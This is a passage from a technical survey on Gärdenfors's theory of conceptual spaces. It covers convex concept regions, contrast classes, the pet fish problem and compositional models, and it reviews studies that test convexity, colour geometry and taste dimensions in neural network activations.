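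A transformer's outputs constrain its activations. Liu and colleagues compare profiles with the states of an automaton, a simple machine that reads a text token by token and accepts or rejects it. The smallest automaton for a given set of texts has exactly one state for each distinct set of possible continuations. Similarly, if a transformer continues two prefixes differently, its activations must differ somewhere. They needn't differ at the last token in every layer, because later tokens can also use the activations at earlier ones. But two prefixes with identical profiles can still have very different activations.

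*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) uses this kind of reasoning to make a prediction about activations. A model's embeddings should contain the summaries of what it has read that it needs to predict the sequence well. For tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads and the number of tosses would be enough. For text from a process with hidden states, the summary is the probability of each state given the text so far. Probes recovered such summaries from transformers, and had more trouble recovering information that seemed about as difficult but wasn't needed for prediction. This work adds a prediction and tests it with a sensible control, but the prediction comes from statistics and doesn't use the enriched category.

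Several methods from 2026 also connect continuations with activations, in order to produce better vectors for comparing texts:

- *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) averages the activations of the tokens a model generates after a text, and finds that this works better than using the activations of the text itself.
- *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) trains a few extra tokens to represent the response a model would give, without generating it.
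- *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) starts from the idea that continuations stand in for a sentence's meaning, but builds its vectors from the values in the attention layers.

Continuation profiles could also make interventions easier to judge. Scott and colleagues swapped the activations of ambiguous words and judged the results by the ten most likely next tokens. A swap might change the next word but leave the rest of the paragraph still about rivers, because the other tokens still carry the original sense. Scoring whole continuations after the swap, as Liu and colleagues do for pairs of sentences, would show whether this happens.

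## Concepts as regions in a space of meaningful dimensions

The theory of conceptual spaces describes how meanings are arranged internally, which a profile of likely continuations leaves open. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University, developed the theory in two books, *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) and *Geometry of Meaning* (2014). In the theory, a thing is a point in a space, a concept is a region, and similar things lie close together. One region can lie inside another, as "tiger" lies inside "mammal", but a word vector can't lie inside another word vector. Gärdenfors intended the theory for human concepts, so applying it to a neural network requires extra assumptions.

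### Dimensions and domains

The axes of the space are quality dimensions, the ways in which people find things similar or different, such as temperature, weight and pitch. Two dimensions are integral if nothing can have a value on one without having a value on the other. Anything with a hue also has a saturation and a brightness, so these three are integral. Dimensions that are not integral, such as hue and height, are separable. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others. Colour is therefore one domain with three dimensions. Hue runs around a circle, saturation runs outwards from grey at the centre, and brightness runs from black to white.

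In *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, Gärdenfors (2024) distinguishes properties from concepts. A property is a convex region of a single domain, and adjectives usually express properties. A concept, such as "apple", combines regions from several domains with information about how much each domain matters and how the domains correlate. On this account, no language should have an adjective meaning "long and hot", which would involve two domains, or a colour word covering green and orange but not the shades between them.

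Vowels illustrate the theory. The two lowest resonances of the voice, F1 and F2, are generally enough to identify a vowel. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) plots results from a 1961 study of American speech, and the recognisable examples of each vowel form a convex region of the F1–F2 plane. People had concepts of vowels long before phoneticians discovered these dimensions.

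### Why the nearest prototype gives convex regions

People find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. The most typical member is the prototype. Gärdenfors suggests that a learner takes the average of a few known examples as the prototype and assigns each new thing to the nearest prototype. A handful of examples is then enough to divide the whole space, which may help explain why children learn words so fast.

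With ordinary Euclidean distance, this rule always produces convex regions. A point x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when ‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − q‖². Expanding both sides cancels ‖x‖² and leaves:

2x · (q − p) ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

In a Euclidean space, the points closer to a prototype p than to a given rival prototype lie on one side of a flat boundary, so they form a convex set. The region for p is the overlap of these sets for all the rivals, and it is convex because any overlap of convex sets is convex.

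City-block distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, does not guarantee convex regions. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (8, 4), the point (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, and (5, 0) is 5 from the first and 7 from the second, so both points belong to the first. Their midpoint, (3, 4), is 7 from the first and 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second. Gärdenfors and Williams, in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, point out that such regions are still star-shaped, meaning that the straight line from any member to the prototype stays inside the region. This is because a step along that line shortens the distance to the prototype by the full length of the step, and can't shorten the distance to any other prototype by more.

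Conceptual space theory uses Euclidean distance within a domain and city-block distance between domains, as Bolt, Coecke and colleagues explain in *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (2017). Because city-block distance can produce non-convex regions, the nearest-prototype rule guarantees convexity for a property like "red", which lies in one domain, but not for a concept like "apple", which spans several.

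### Context as a change of weights

Context can change how much each domain counts. If w_D is the weight of domain D, the distance between two things is:

d(x, y) = Σ_D w_D d_D(x, y)

Here d_D is the Euclidean distance within the domain, which can have weights of its own. For example, let colour run from 0 (green) to 1 (yellow) and sourness from 0 to 1, and put a lemon at (0.9, 0.9), a banana at (0.9, 0.1) and a lime at (0.2, 0.9). Whether a lemon is more like a banana or a lime then depends on the purpose:

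| Context | Colour weight | Taste weight | Lemon to banana | Lemon to lime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Painting a still life | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Making a drink | 0.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.35 |

Gärdenfors uses the same mechanism for words. In "five apples" the shape of the apples matters, while in "two cups of apple" the material matters and the shape hardly does. "Roe" and "caviar" both denote fish eggs, but "roe" gives more weight to biology and "caviar" to food. The mechanism suits related senses like these better than homonyms. The two senses of "bank" differ in nearly every domain, so each sense needs its own region, and the context has to select one.

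If the context sets the same weights for every concept, it only stretches the axes. Stretching keeps straight lines straight, so convex regions remain convex. But Gärdenfors stores weights with each category, and Hernández-Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* shows that categories with different weights can have non-convex regions. Suppose that category A has its prototype at 0 on a line, category B has its prototype at 3, and distances to B count double. The points between 2 and 6 then belong to B and the points on both sides belong to A, so the region for A is in two pieces. Gärdenfors and Williams avoid this problem when they give categories different sizes by subtracting a constant for each category from the squared distance, which keeps the boundaries flat.

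### Contrast classes

Gärdenfors (1995), in *Meanings as Conceptual Structures*, uses contrast classes to explain cases that changing weights doesn't, such as why people call hair "red" when it is nearly orange. The possible colours of hair, skin or wine fill only a small part of the colour space. People treat that part as a smaller copy of the whole space and apply the usual colour words within it. "White" skin is therefore the lightest skin, although its colour is pinkish.

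Invented numbers show how this could work for "red". Measure hue in degrees, with yellow at 60, orange at 30, red at 0 and purple at −60. Suppose that "red" always applies to the fifth of the range farthest from yellow:

| Contrast class | Range of hues | Hues that count as "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn leaves | 60 to 0 | 12 to 0, plain red |
| Hair | 45 to 15 | 21 to 15, between orange and red |
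| Wine | 60 to −30 | −12 to −30, purplish red |

Gärdenfors applies the idea to other adjectives too. The same tap water can be hot for water in general and cold for a bath.

New weights only stretch a region, while a contrast class also shifts it. But the geometry doesn't determine which word people will use. Gärdenfors notes that Catalan speakers call red wine "black", and that Portuguese "green" wine gets its name from unripe grapes. The account also requires only that the smaller space keep the general layout of the full one. This leaves so much freedom in how to stretch the space that almost any shift in the meaning of "red" could fit after the fact, unless one fixes the mapping in advance and tests it on other words.

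### The pet fish problem

The simplest way to combine two concepts is to take the overlap of their regions. This works for membership, since a goldfish is both a pet and a fish, but it fails for typicality. *Compositionality and Concepts* (Hampton, 2017) describes the standard example, in which a goldfish or guppy matches the prototype of a pet fish, although that prototype is not just the pet and fish prototypes joined together. Suppose a goldfish has a typicality of 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish. Taking the smaller number gives 0.4 for "pet fish" and multiplying gives 0.2, but people consider a goldfish an excellent example of a pet fish.

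In *Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors combines two concepts by letting the first modify the second, rather than by intersecting them. The modifier's regions replace the noun's regions in the domains they share, within the limits of the noun's contrast class. A stone lion therefore has a lion's shape but is made of stone, whereas the intersection of stone things and lions is empty. Similarly, "pet" replaces a fish's usual habitat with a home. Correlations between domains can then adjust other properties, such as size, since fish that live in homes are mostly small.

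If a prototype is the average of known examples, the pet fish prototype need not lie between the fish and pet prototypes. Suppose the known fish are a cod (80 cm), a salmon (75), a trout (40), a goldfish (10) and a guppy (5), and the known pets are a dog (80), a cat (45), a rabbit (40) and the same goldfish and guppy. The average fish is 42 cm long and the average pet is 36 cm. A pet fish halfway between these prototypes would be 39 cm long, nearly the size of the trout, but the two animals in both categories average only 7.5 cm. The goldfish is 32 cm from the fish prototype and 26 cm from the pet prototype, but only 2.5 cm from the pet fish prototype.

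This solution relies on experience with pet fish as well as the meanings of "pet" and "fish". *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts* discusses a feature that also comes from such experience, "live in tanks", which belongs to the prototype of a pet fish but not to that of a pet or a fish. The theory can therefore represent the combined concept, but the two original concepts don't always determine it.

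### Composing regions by grammar

*Interacting Conceptual Spaces* (Bolt, Coecke and colleagues, 2016; longer version 2017) combines conceptual spaces with DisCoCat. It keeps the pregroup grammar and the functor but replaces vectors with convex regions and linear maps with convex relations. A relation is a set of pairs. It is convex if, whenever it pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, it also pairs every mixture of a₁ and a₂ with the mixture of b₁ and b₂ in the same proportions.

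An adjective is a relation between the noun space and itself. "Yellow" pairs each yellow point with itself and drops all other points. In the 2016 version, "yellow" covers hues from 45 to 75 and "banana" covers 60 to 95, so "yellow banana" covers the overlap, 60 to 75.

"Soft" is harder to model, because a soft apple is firmer than a soft banana. On a texture scale from 0 (liquid) to 1 (solid), Bolt and colleagues give bananas textures from 0.2 to 0.5 and apples 0.5 to 0.8. "Soft" applies to bananas up to 0.35 and apples up to 0.6. This relation isn't convex, because the midpoint between a soft banana at 0.35 and a soft apple at 0.55 has a texture of 0.45, which is too firm for a soft banana and too soft for any apple. Adding the missing mixtures would make the relation convex, but some bananas with a texture of 0.45 would then count as soft, which would weaken the dependence on the noun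 that the example was meant to capture.

A transitive verb is a set of triples, each with a subject, a sentence meaning and an object. In this example, sentence meanings record only whether an event is positive and whether it is surprising. To compose a sentence, one keeps the triples whose subject and object lie in the regions for the two nouns. "Bananas taste sweet" is positive, and surprising only if the bananas are green. "Beer tastes sweet" is negative and surprising. "Taste" isn't convex either, because it contains separate cases for bananas and beer with nothing in between.

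Bolt and colleagues call their model a proof of concept, and they chose all the regions by hand. Negation remains unsolved, since the things that are not yellow generally don't form a convex region. The examples suggest a more basic difficulty, because words whose effect depends on the noun tend to have a separate rule for each kind of noun, while convexity requires the rules to blend.

### Fuzzy and quantum versions

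Many concepts have no sharp boundary. In a fuzzy version by Tull, whose work on string diagrams appeared earlier, each point x belongs to a concept to some degree C(x) between 0 and 1. One could simply require the points above any given degree to form a convex region, but this can fail when domains combine. Suppose that on each of two domains, membership is 1 at the point 0 and 0.4 everywhere else up to 1. If one multiplies the degrees, (0, 1) and (1, 0) both get 0.4, but their midpoint gets only 0.16. Tull therefore requires C to be log-concave, which means that for any p between 0 and 1:

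C(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ C(x)^p C(y)^(1−p)

Multiplying two log-concave functions gives another, so the problem disappears. Bell curves qualify, and so do convex regions with sharp edges.

Tull and colleagues also have a quantum version, in which a domain is a quantum system. A thing is a density matrix ρ, like those Piedeleu and colleagues used for ambiguous words, and a concept is a matrix E. The degree to which the thing belongs to the concept is the trace of Eρ, the sum of its diagonal entries. They trained such a model on images of simple shapes, with domains for shape, colour, size and position. E can also link domains, as in "a red circle or a blue square".

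Because the trace is linear in ρ, the density matrices that reach a given degree of membership automatically form a convex set for every possible E. But a mixture of two density matrices represents uncertainty about which of two things is present, not a thing halfway between them, so this convexity doesn't support the original claim about intermediate shades.

### Is convexity general, and who chooses the dimensions?

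Hernández-Conde argues that the usual reasons for convexity support only star shapes. A star-shaped region also has more and less typical members, and a learner still needs to remember only the prototypes. The evidence for convexity comes mostly from perception, especially colour. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) also proposes star-shaped regions, partly because convexity can conflict with correlations between dimensions. Suppose a green, unripe fruit and a red, ripe fruit are at opposite corners of a rectangle. With city-block distance, every point in the rectangle lies between them. A region that is convex in this sense and contains both fruits must also contain a green, fully ripe one.

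*Spaces in the Brain* defends convexity on the grounds that it makes categories easier to learn and communication more effective. Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, shows that under very general assumptions convex categories emerge as communication strategies evolve, so the theory need not assume them. These arguments make convexity plausible for simple adjectives but don't establish it for nouns like "apple", which involve several domains.

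Whether a region is convex also depends on the coordinates. The region "outside" a house surrounds the house, so it isn't convex on an ordinary map. Gärdenfors makes it convex by using distance and direction from the house as coordinates. This is reasonable for spatial words, but someone free to choose any coordinates could make almost any region convex. "Grue", an artificial word for things that are green before some date and blue after it, is not convex in the ordinary space of colour and time, but someone could construct a space in which it is. Convexity therefore constrains concepts only if one chooses the dimensions for reasons other than making the regions convex.

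Gärdenfors agrees that too little is known about the dimensions, and in both 1995 and 2004 he named this as the main obstacle to progress. Some are probably innate and others learned, since children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass until they are about five. Researchers can recover dimensions from similarity judgements with multidimensional scaling, which places things so that the distances between them match the judgements. This gives independent grounds for choosing the dimensions, but it has worked almost only for perception.

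Abstract concepts such as "law" or "inflation" are harder to place. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* describes the theory's proposal that abstract concepts get their structure through metaphor, by reusing the geometry of a more concrete domain. The phrase "in pain", for example, describes an emotion as if it were a place. But in 2024 Gärdenfors still left most abstract words for later work, and conceded that the single-domain rule depends largely on how one describes abstract domains.

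### Two predictions for a neural network

If a trained network organises concepts as Gärdenfors describes, its activations should have two properties.

**Concept regions should be convex.** If two activations both lead the network to treat something as red, every activation on the line between them should too. Some methods of testing this find convexity everywhere. A classifier that picks the highest of several linear scores always has convex regions, for the same reason that the nearest-prototype rule does. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 points in general position however they are labelled, so even random labels can look convex. A better test would feed activations from along that line into the rest of the network and compare the results with those for randomly grouped words.

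**Context should reweight dimensions.** Let x be a word's activation in a neutral sentence, written in meaningful dimensions. The frameworks differ in what a context does to x. The last column gives how many numbers each account has to fit per context if there are ten dimensions:

| Account | Activation in context | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | x + b | 10 |
| Reweighting | Dx, where D is diagonal | 10 |
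| Contrast class, simplest form | Dx + b | 20 |
| DisCoCat adjective | Mx, where M is any matrix | 100 |

Reweighting changes the distances between words, but addition does not. One could fit each account on some colour words and test it on others. For causal models, the context should come before the colour word, as in "The wine is red".

Reweighting can also be tested without knowing the dimensions. Diagonal matrices commute, so applying the weights (2, 0.5) and then (1, 3) gives (2, 1.5) in either order. They still commute when written in another coordinate system, so if contexts reweight dimensions, unrestricted matrices fitted to each context should commute too. Arbitrary DisCoCat matrices need not commute. Matrices that change the activations very little also nearly commute, so the fitted matrices should be compared with random matrices that change the activations by the same amount.

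## Tests of convexity and meaningful dimensions in trained networks

If neural networks organise concepts as Gärdenfors describes, the concepts should form convex regions and be ordered along meaningful dimensions, and context should change the weights of those dimensions. Researchers have tested convexity on activations, but many tests of meaningful dimensions use only a model's answers. Answers are weaker evidence of internal geometry, because a model can reproduce the statement that lemons are sourer than bananas from its training text without representing either fruit on a scale of sourness.

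### Straight lines and shortest paths

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) developed two convexity scores. Both begin with a network that sorts items into classes, such as newsgroup posts into topics. A class's region contains every item the network assigns to that class, rightly or wrongly. If a pretrained network has no classifier, they train one linear layer on top and leave the rest unchanged.

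The Euclidean score applies the definition of convexity directly:

1. Take two items from the same class and record their activations at some layer.
2. Mark ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between them.
3. Feed each point through the remaining layers and note which class comes out.
4. Score the pair by the share of points that stay in the class.

If eight of the ten points between two posts about baseball are classified as baseball, the pair scores 0.8. The class's score is the average over many pairs.

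The graph score allows for activations that lie on a curved surface, where a straight line between two points would leave the surface. It links each item to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path along these links between two items of the same class. The score is the share of items along the path that belong to that class. For example, a path through three baseball posts and one hockey post scores 0.75. The score is 1 if the two items are directly linked and 0 if no path connects them.

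The graph and Euclidean scores can disagree. If baseball posts fill a crescent-shaped region, they can have a perfect graph score even though the region isn't convex. A convex region can have a low graph score if its items form two separate clumps and the path between them runs through items on other topics. Gärdenfors's claim that every shade between two reds is red corresponds to the Euclidean score.

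A theorem guarantees a Euclidean score of 100% in the last layer, even for a network with random weights, because the final step just picks the highest of several linear scores. Only earlier layers can fail the test, and a rise towards 100% near the end is unsurprising because late transformer layers usually change the activation only slightly before it reaches the classifier.

### Convexity before fine-tuning and accuracy after it

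Tětková and colleagues tested networks for images, sound, body movement, blood cells and text. Their text model was RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model from 2019 related to BERT, and their text data were roughly 18,000 newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The model classified 60% of posts correctly when only the linear layer was trained, and about 69% after the whole network was fine-tuned.

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half of the network, where the theorem makes a rise likely. Its graph convexity stayed roughly constant from the first layers to the last, so much of it may come from shared vocabulary, since posts about baseball use baseball words. Randomly assigned labels gave a graph score of only 5.1%, but any labels related to vocabulary would easily score higher. A stronger control would compute the same score from word counts.

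Gärdenfors argues that convex concepts are easier to learn. To test this, Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall afterwards (the share of the class's items that the network recognises). Across all five domains, the correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounted for roughly 5% of the variance in recall.

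The supplement to the journal version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), gives separate figures for each domain. They show how much of the variance in recall a straight-line fit on graph convexity explains:

| Domain | Classes | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 7.2% |
| Text | 20 | 12.1% |
| Sound | 10 | 0.8% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 18.3% |
| Body movement | 4 | 69.0% |
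| All together, with 50 image classes | 92 | 26.8% |

The combined figure is much higher than the preprint's 5%, but it is hard to interpret. Convexity scores depend on the number of classes and the amount of data, and according to the preprint they should not be compared directly across domains. In a combined fit, differences between domains can look like an effect of convexity. The image result is the most reliable because it covers 1,000 classes. The text figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, below the roughly 0.44 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with 20 classes.

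The supplement also compares graph convexity with a simpler statistic, intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a class's activations. For images, graph convexity predicted later accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.265, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for three estimates of intrinsic dimension. But the comparison omits the most obvious alternative, how well the linear layer already recognises each class before fine-tuning. Graph convexity may largely measure how cleanly the classes separate, since its correlation with the silhouette score, a standard measure of separation, was 0.86 across 24 ways of clustering image activations.

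In *Peeking inside AI brains* (2025), an article for the researchers' university, Jensen reports that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a specialist task. The data support a modest correlation. Testing whether convexity itself helps would require making some classes more convex before fine-tuning, without also making them easier to recognise, and comparing the results.

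These tests also use categories that people chose. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that models may use distinctions that people have no concept for, and that methods based on human labels would miss them. The journal supplement suggests using clusters of activations as the classes instead. That would avoid human labels, but k-means, a common clustering method, assigns each point to the nearest centre, so its regions are convex by construction, for the same reason as Gärdenfors's prototype regions.

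### Convexity and human similarity judgements

A network could have convex concepts and still arrange them differently from people. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) examined this in vision transformers in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, using pictures of everyday objects. People had seen three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. For the network, the two pictures with the most similar activations were paired, and the third counted as its choice. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and people matched each other 67% of the time.

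In the first half of the networks, graph convexity and agreement with people both rose, and the two were strongly correlated. In the late layers of fine-tuned networks, the correlation was strongly negative. There were only six pretrained and six fine-tuned networks, so a correlation across networks at any one layer rests on few points. Comparing the same networks before and after fine-tuning is more informative. These are three of the six, measured at the last layer:

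| Network | Convexity before | Convexity after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | 56.5% | 72.5% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| BEiT large | 20.2% | 71.7% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| data2vec base | 40.2% | 66.3% | 41.2% | 33.8% |

Fine-tuning made the concepts of all six networks more convex, by 27 percentage points on average, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points. A network's concepts can therefore become much more convex while their arrangement becomes hardly more like people's.

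Dorszewski and colleagues also fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, to make the activations match people's choices better. In the last layer of the pretrained networks, agreement rose by 13.7 points and graph convexity by 3.1. But an invertible map of this kind can't change Euclidean convexity, because it sends straight lines to straight lines. The gain in graph convexity reflects changes in which items are neighbours, so it isn't evidence for convexity in Gärdenfors's sense.

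### Colour

Colour is a good domain for testing meaningful dimensions because it already has a standard space, CIELAB, in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Abdou and colleagues that models trained only on text recover part of CIELAB's layout.

In a newer study of activations, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found a weak match with CIELAB. They gave colour descriptions, ranging from "dark green" to names like "garden's darkest night", to six open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. At every layer, they averaged the activations of each description's tokens, then compared the similarities between descriptions with the similarities between their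 known colours in CIELAB. The scores were between 0.0 and 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. They peaked in the early to middle layers and fell towards the output.

Yet a linear probe classified colours with up to 96.7% accuracy at the layers where the match peaked. So the activations contain a lot of information about colour but don't have the overall shape of colour space. The colour representations for different languages matched each other better than any of them matched CIELAB, with scores of 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn the geometry of colour language more than that of colour perception.

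The weak match doesn't refute the theory of conceptual spaces. Colour is one of many domains in the theory, so it should occupy only part of an activation. The activation for "olive oil", one of the names in the data, presumably also reflects food and cooking. A fairer test would be to fit a few directions to the CIELAB distances between some colours, then check whether they reproduce the distances between others. Repeating the procedure with shuffled colours would show how good a match can arise by chance.

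Igali and Shamoi tested eleven vision transformers with a stricter control. They compared the networks with 86 overlapping colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a shade can be partly red and partly dark red. They then removed the part of the match that CIELAB distances could explain. For two networks trained to fill in missing parts of images, the remaining correlation was about 0.46. For the other nine, it ranged from −0.03 to 0.28.

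This suggests that graded categories capture something that perceptual distance misses, as the fuzzy version of conceptual spaces would predict. However, the categories use hue, saturation and intensity values calculated from an image's pixels, so a network that learns to reconstruct pixels might match those values without having anything like human colour categories. To rule out this simpler explanation, the test would also have to control for distances between pixel values.

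### Taste and size in models' answers

Taste has dimensions that are easier to order than hue, which runs in a circle. Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023), in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, used ratings of 590 foods by twelve trained tasters. To rank foods by sweetness, they gave GPT-3 models text such as "apple tastes" and recorded the probability of "sweet" as the next word. They compared the ranking with the tasters' using Spearman's correlation:

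| Dimension | GPT-3 ada (smallest) | GPT-3 davinci (largest) | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.175 | 0.550 | 0.691 |
| Salty | 0.085 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| Sour | 0.122 | 0.333 | 0.439 |
| Bitter | 0.164 | 0.272 | 0.247 |
| Umami | 0.225 | 0.570 | 0.344 |
| Fatty | 0.107 | 0.520 | 0.640 |

DeBERTa, a much smaller model fine-tuned on general facts about the properties of things, beat the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, on four of the six dimensions. Davinci also made some large mistakes. For sweetness, it ranked cooked green cabbage 49th, while the tasters ranked it 512th, and it ranked fruit cake 265th, while the tasters ranked it 41st.

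Next-word probabilities are a poor measure of a quality dimension because people rarely write down the obvious. "Green banana", for example, is more common in text than "yellow banana". Asking the model directly can work better. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank objects, and repaired missing and duplicated items by hand, its rankings ordered 99.1% of pairs correctly by height, 99.1% by size and 84.9% by mass. This shows that GPT-4 can compare sizes, but the test didn't examine its activations.

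In *Ranking Entities along Conceptual Space Dimensions with LLMs*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2024) fine-tuned models to compare entities along these dimensions. Training on readily available features helped somewhat with perceptual ones, but the best results seemed to require training on some perceptual examples too.

### Reading taste from activations

In a later paper, *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025), Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert used a model's activations directly. They prompted the model to describe "food item banana" in one word and took the activation vector of the prompt's last token. They obtained a second vector from "a very sweet food" and used the dot product of the two vectors as the banana's sweetness score.

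With unmodified Llama-3-8B, this method picked the food with more of a given taste in 53.5% of pairs, hardly better than guessing. The activations for foods and for general descriptions lay in different parts of the space. After fine-tuning to bring the two together, accuracy rose to about 73%. The fine-tuning data included no taste ratings, so the model must have learned about taste earlier. For sweetness, its scores correlated at 0.75 with the tasters' ratings.

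The scores before and after fine-tuning don't establish whether the original Llama had a usable sweetness dimension. Before fine-tuning, a probe trained on rated foods might have found a dimension that the description missed, and the higher score came after fine-tuning had changed the activations. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the unmodified model, test it on new foods, and compare it with a probe trained on shuffled ratings.

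Answers from larger models don't settle the question either. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, did slightly worse on taste than the fine-tuned Llama, but it compared sizes correctly in 98.2% of pairs, against 75.3% for Llama's activations. The most capable models of 2026 are mostly closed, so outside researchers can test their answers but not their activations.

Even a clear sweetness direction would be weak evidence for conceptual spaces in particular, because the linear representation hypothesis predicts one too. Conceptual-space theory makes the further claim that the dimensions together determine similarity. Kumar and colleagues expect their six taste dimensions to predict people's similarity judgements better than the original activations do, but they leave that test to future work.

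### Does the prompt change the weights?

Convexity tests can't show whether a model reweights its dimensions with every prompt, because reweighting only stretches the space and leaves the Euclidean convexity score unchanged.

The psychologist Amos Tversky found that people's similarity judgements can depend on the order of comparison. For example, people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. A distance with fixed weights is the same in both directions, so conceptual spaces can explain the difference only if the order changes the weights. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) tested for this effect in language models' answers about pairs of countries. Some models showed it, but changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, could make the effect disappear.

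Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how prompts change the activations for about 1,000 words in 23 open models of 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt put the word near the end. One used the phrase "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of" followed by the word, and four others drew attention to the word's category, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge. They subtracted the word's activation after a neutral prompt from its activation after each of these prompts to see how far and in what direction it had moved.

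The words typically moved at an angle of 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction. The angle would be zero if context only added a fixed vector, and about 90 degrees if the directions were random. A shared shift therefore explains a good part of the movement, but a large part depends on the word. That part follows a pattern, with directions varying less for concrete words than for abstract ones. Hu and colleagues also used similarities between movements in one model to predict, better than chance, how new words would move in another.

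This counts against the purely additive account, but it doesn't favour reweighting over the alternatives. Under reweighting, a word's movement depends on its starting position, so similar words should move similarly. A separate matrix for each context, as in DisCoCat, would produce the same pattern, as would almost any smooth function of the starting activation. Hu and colleagues did not fit any dimension weights.

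A direct test could use the rated foods, with their typical sizes added:

1. Record each food's activation after a neutral prompt, a prompt about taste and a prompt about size. The food comes last, so that a causal model can use the prompt.
2. Using the neutral prompt and half of the foods, find seven directions that predict size and the six tastes.
3. Using the same foods, measure how far the prompts about taste and size stretch or shrink the spread along each direction, after correcting for any change in overall spread.
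4. Use these weights to predict the activations of the other foods.

If the taste prompt doubles the spread along the sweetness direction, a food 3 units sweeter than average after the neutral prompt should be 6 units sweeter after the taste prompt. If context only adds a vector, the food should still be 3 units sweeter than average. Reweighting should fit clearly better than a shift alone and about as well as an unrestricted matrix, which has many more parameters. Differently worded prompts about taste should give similar weights, while prompts about an irrelevant topic should not.

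An intervention could then show whether the model uses the weights. Among a strawberry, a watermelon and a radish, the radish is the odd one out by taste and the watermelon by size. After a neutral prompt, researchers could rescale the three foods' activations with the taste weights and see whether the model picks the radish more often. Equally large rescalings along random directions should have much less effect.

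## Attention as convex mixing

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so each head's output is a weighted average of its value vectors. In the earlier example of "pond the bank", the output for "bank" was (0.446, 1.338), which lies inside the triangle with corners at the three value vectors, (0, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a hypothesis about activations on this averaging and cites Gärdenfors's convex regions as a motivation.

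The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis holds that an activation is the sum of a few convex mixtures, each of which combines landmark points, or archetypes, from one group. For example, a patch of a photograph might be mostly rabbit among the animals, mostly brown among the colours and mostly fluffy among the textures. Each archetype is a point, so a mixture can move towards "rabbit" only until it consists entirely of "rabbit". The linear representation hypothesis instead treats "rabbit" as a direction, along which an activation can extend without limit.

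### From one head to a sum of polytopes

The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For three points that aren't in a line, it is a triangle. The hull of any finite number of points is a polytope, a shape with corners and flat sides. The derivation has three steps:

1. A head with value vectors vⱼ and softmax weights αⱼ returns Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ. Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the result lies in the convex hull of the value vectors.
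2. The head's output matrix W changes this to Σⱼ αⱼ(Wvⱼ). The corners have moved, but the weights are the same, so the result lies in the hull of the moved corners.
3. The layer adds up the heads' outputs. The Minkowski sum of several regions contains every point one can get by adding one point from each, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' hulls.

Suppose that one head attends only to three animal words and another only to two colour words. The vectors below already include the output matrices:

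| Head | Token | Vector | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | rabbit | (1, 0) | 0.7 |
| Animal | fox | (5, 0) | 0.2 |
| Animal | cat | (1, 4) | 0.1 |
| Colour | brown | (0, 1) | 0.75 |
| Colour | white | (2, 3) | 0.25 |

The animal head returns (1.8, 0.4), the colour head returns (0.5, 1.5), and the layer adds them to get (2.3, 1.9). As the weights vary, the animal head's outputs fill a triangle and the colour head's outputs fill a line segment. Their Minkowski sum is a pentagon with corners at (1, 1), (5, 1), (7, 3), (3, 7) and (1, 5). Each corner is one animal plus one colour, such as (7, 3) for a white fox. The sixth combination, a white rabbit, is at (3, 3), inside the pentagon.

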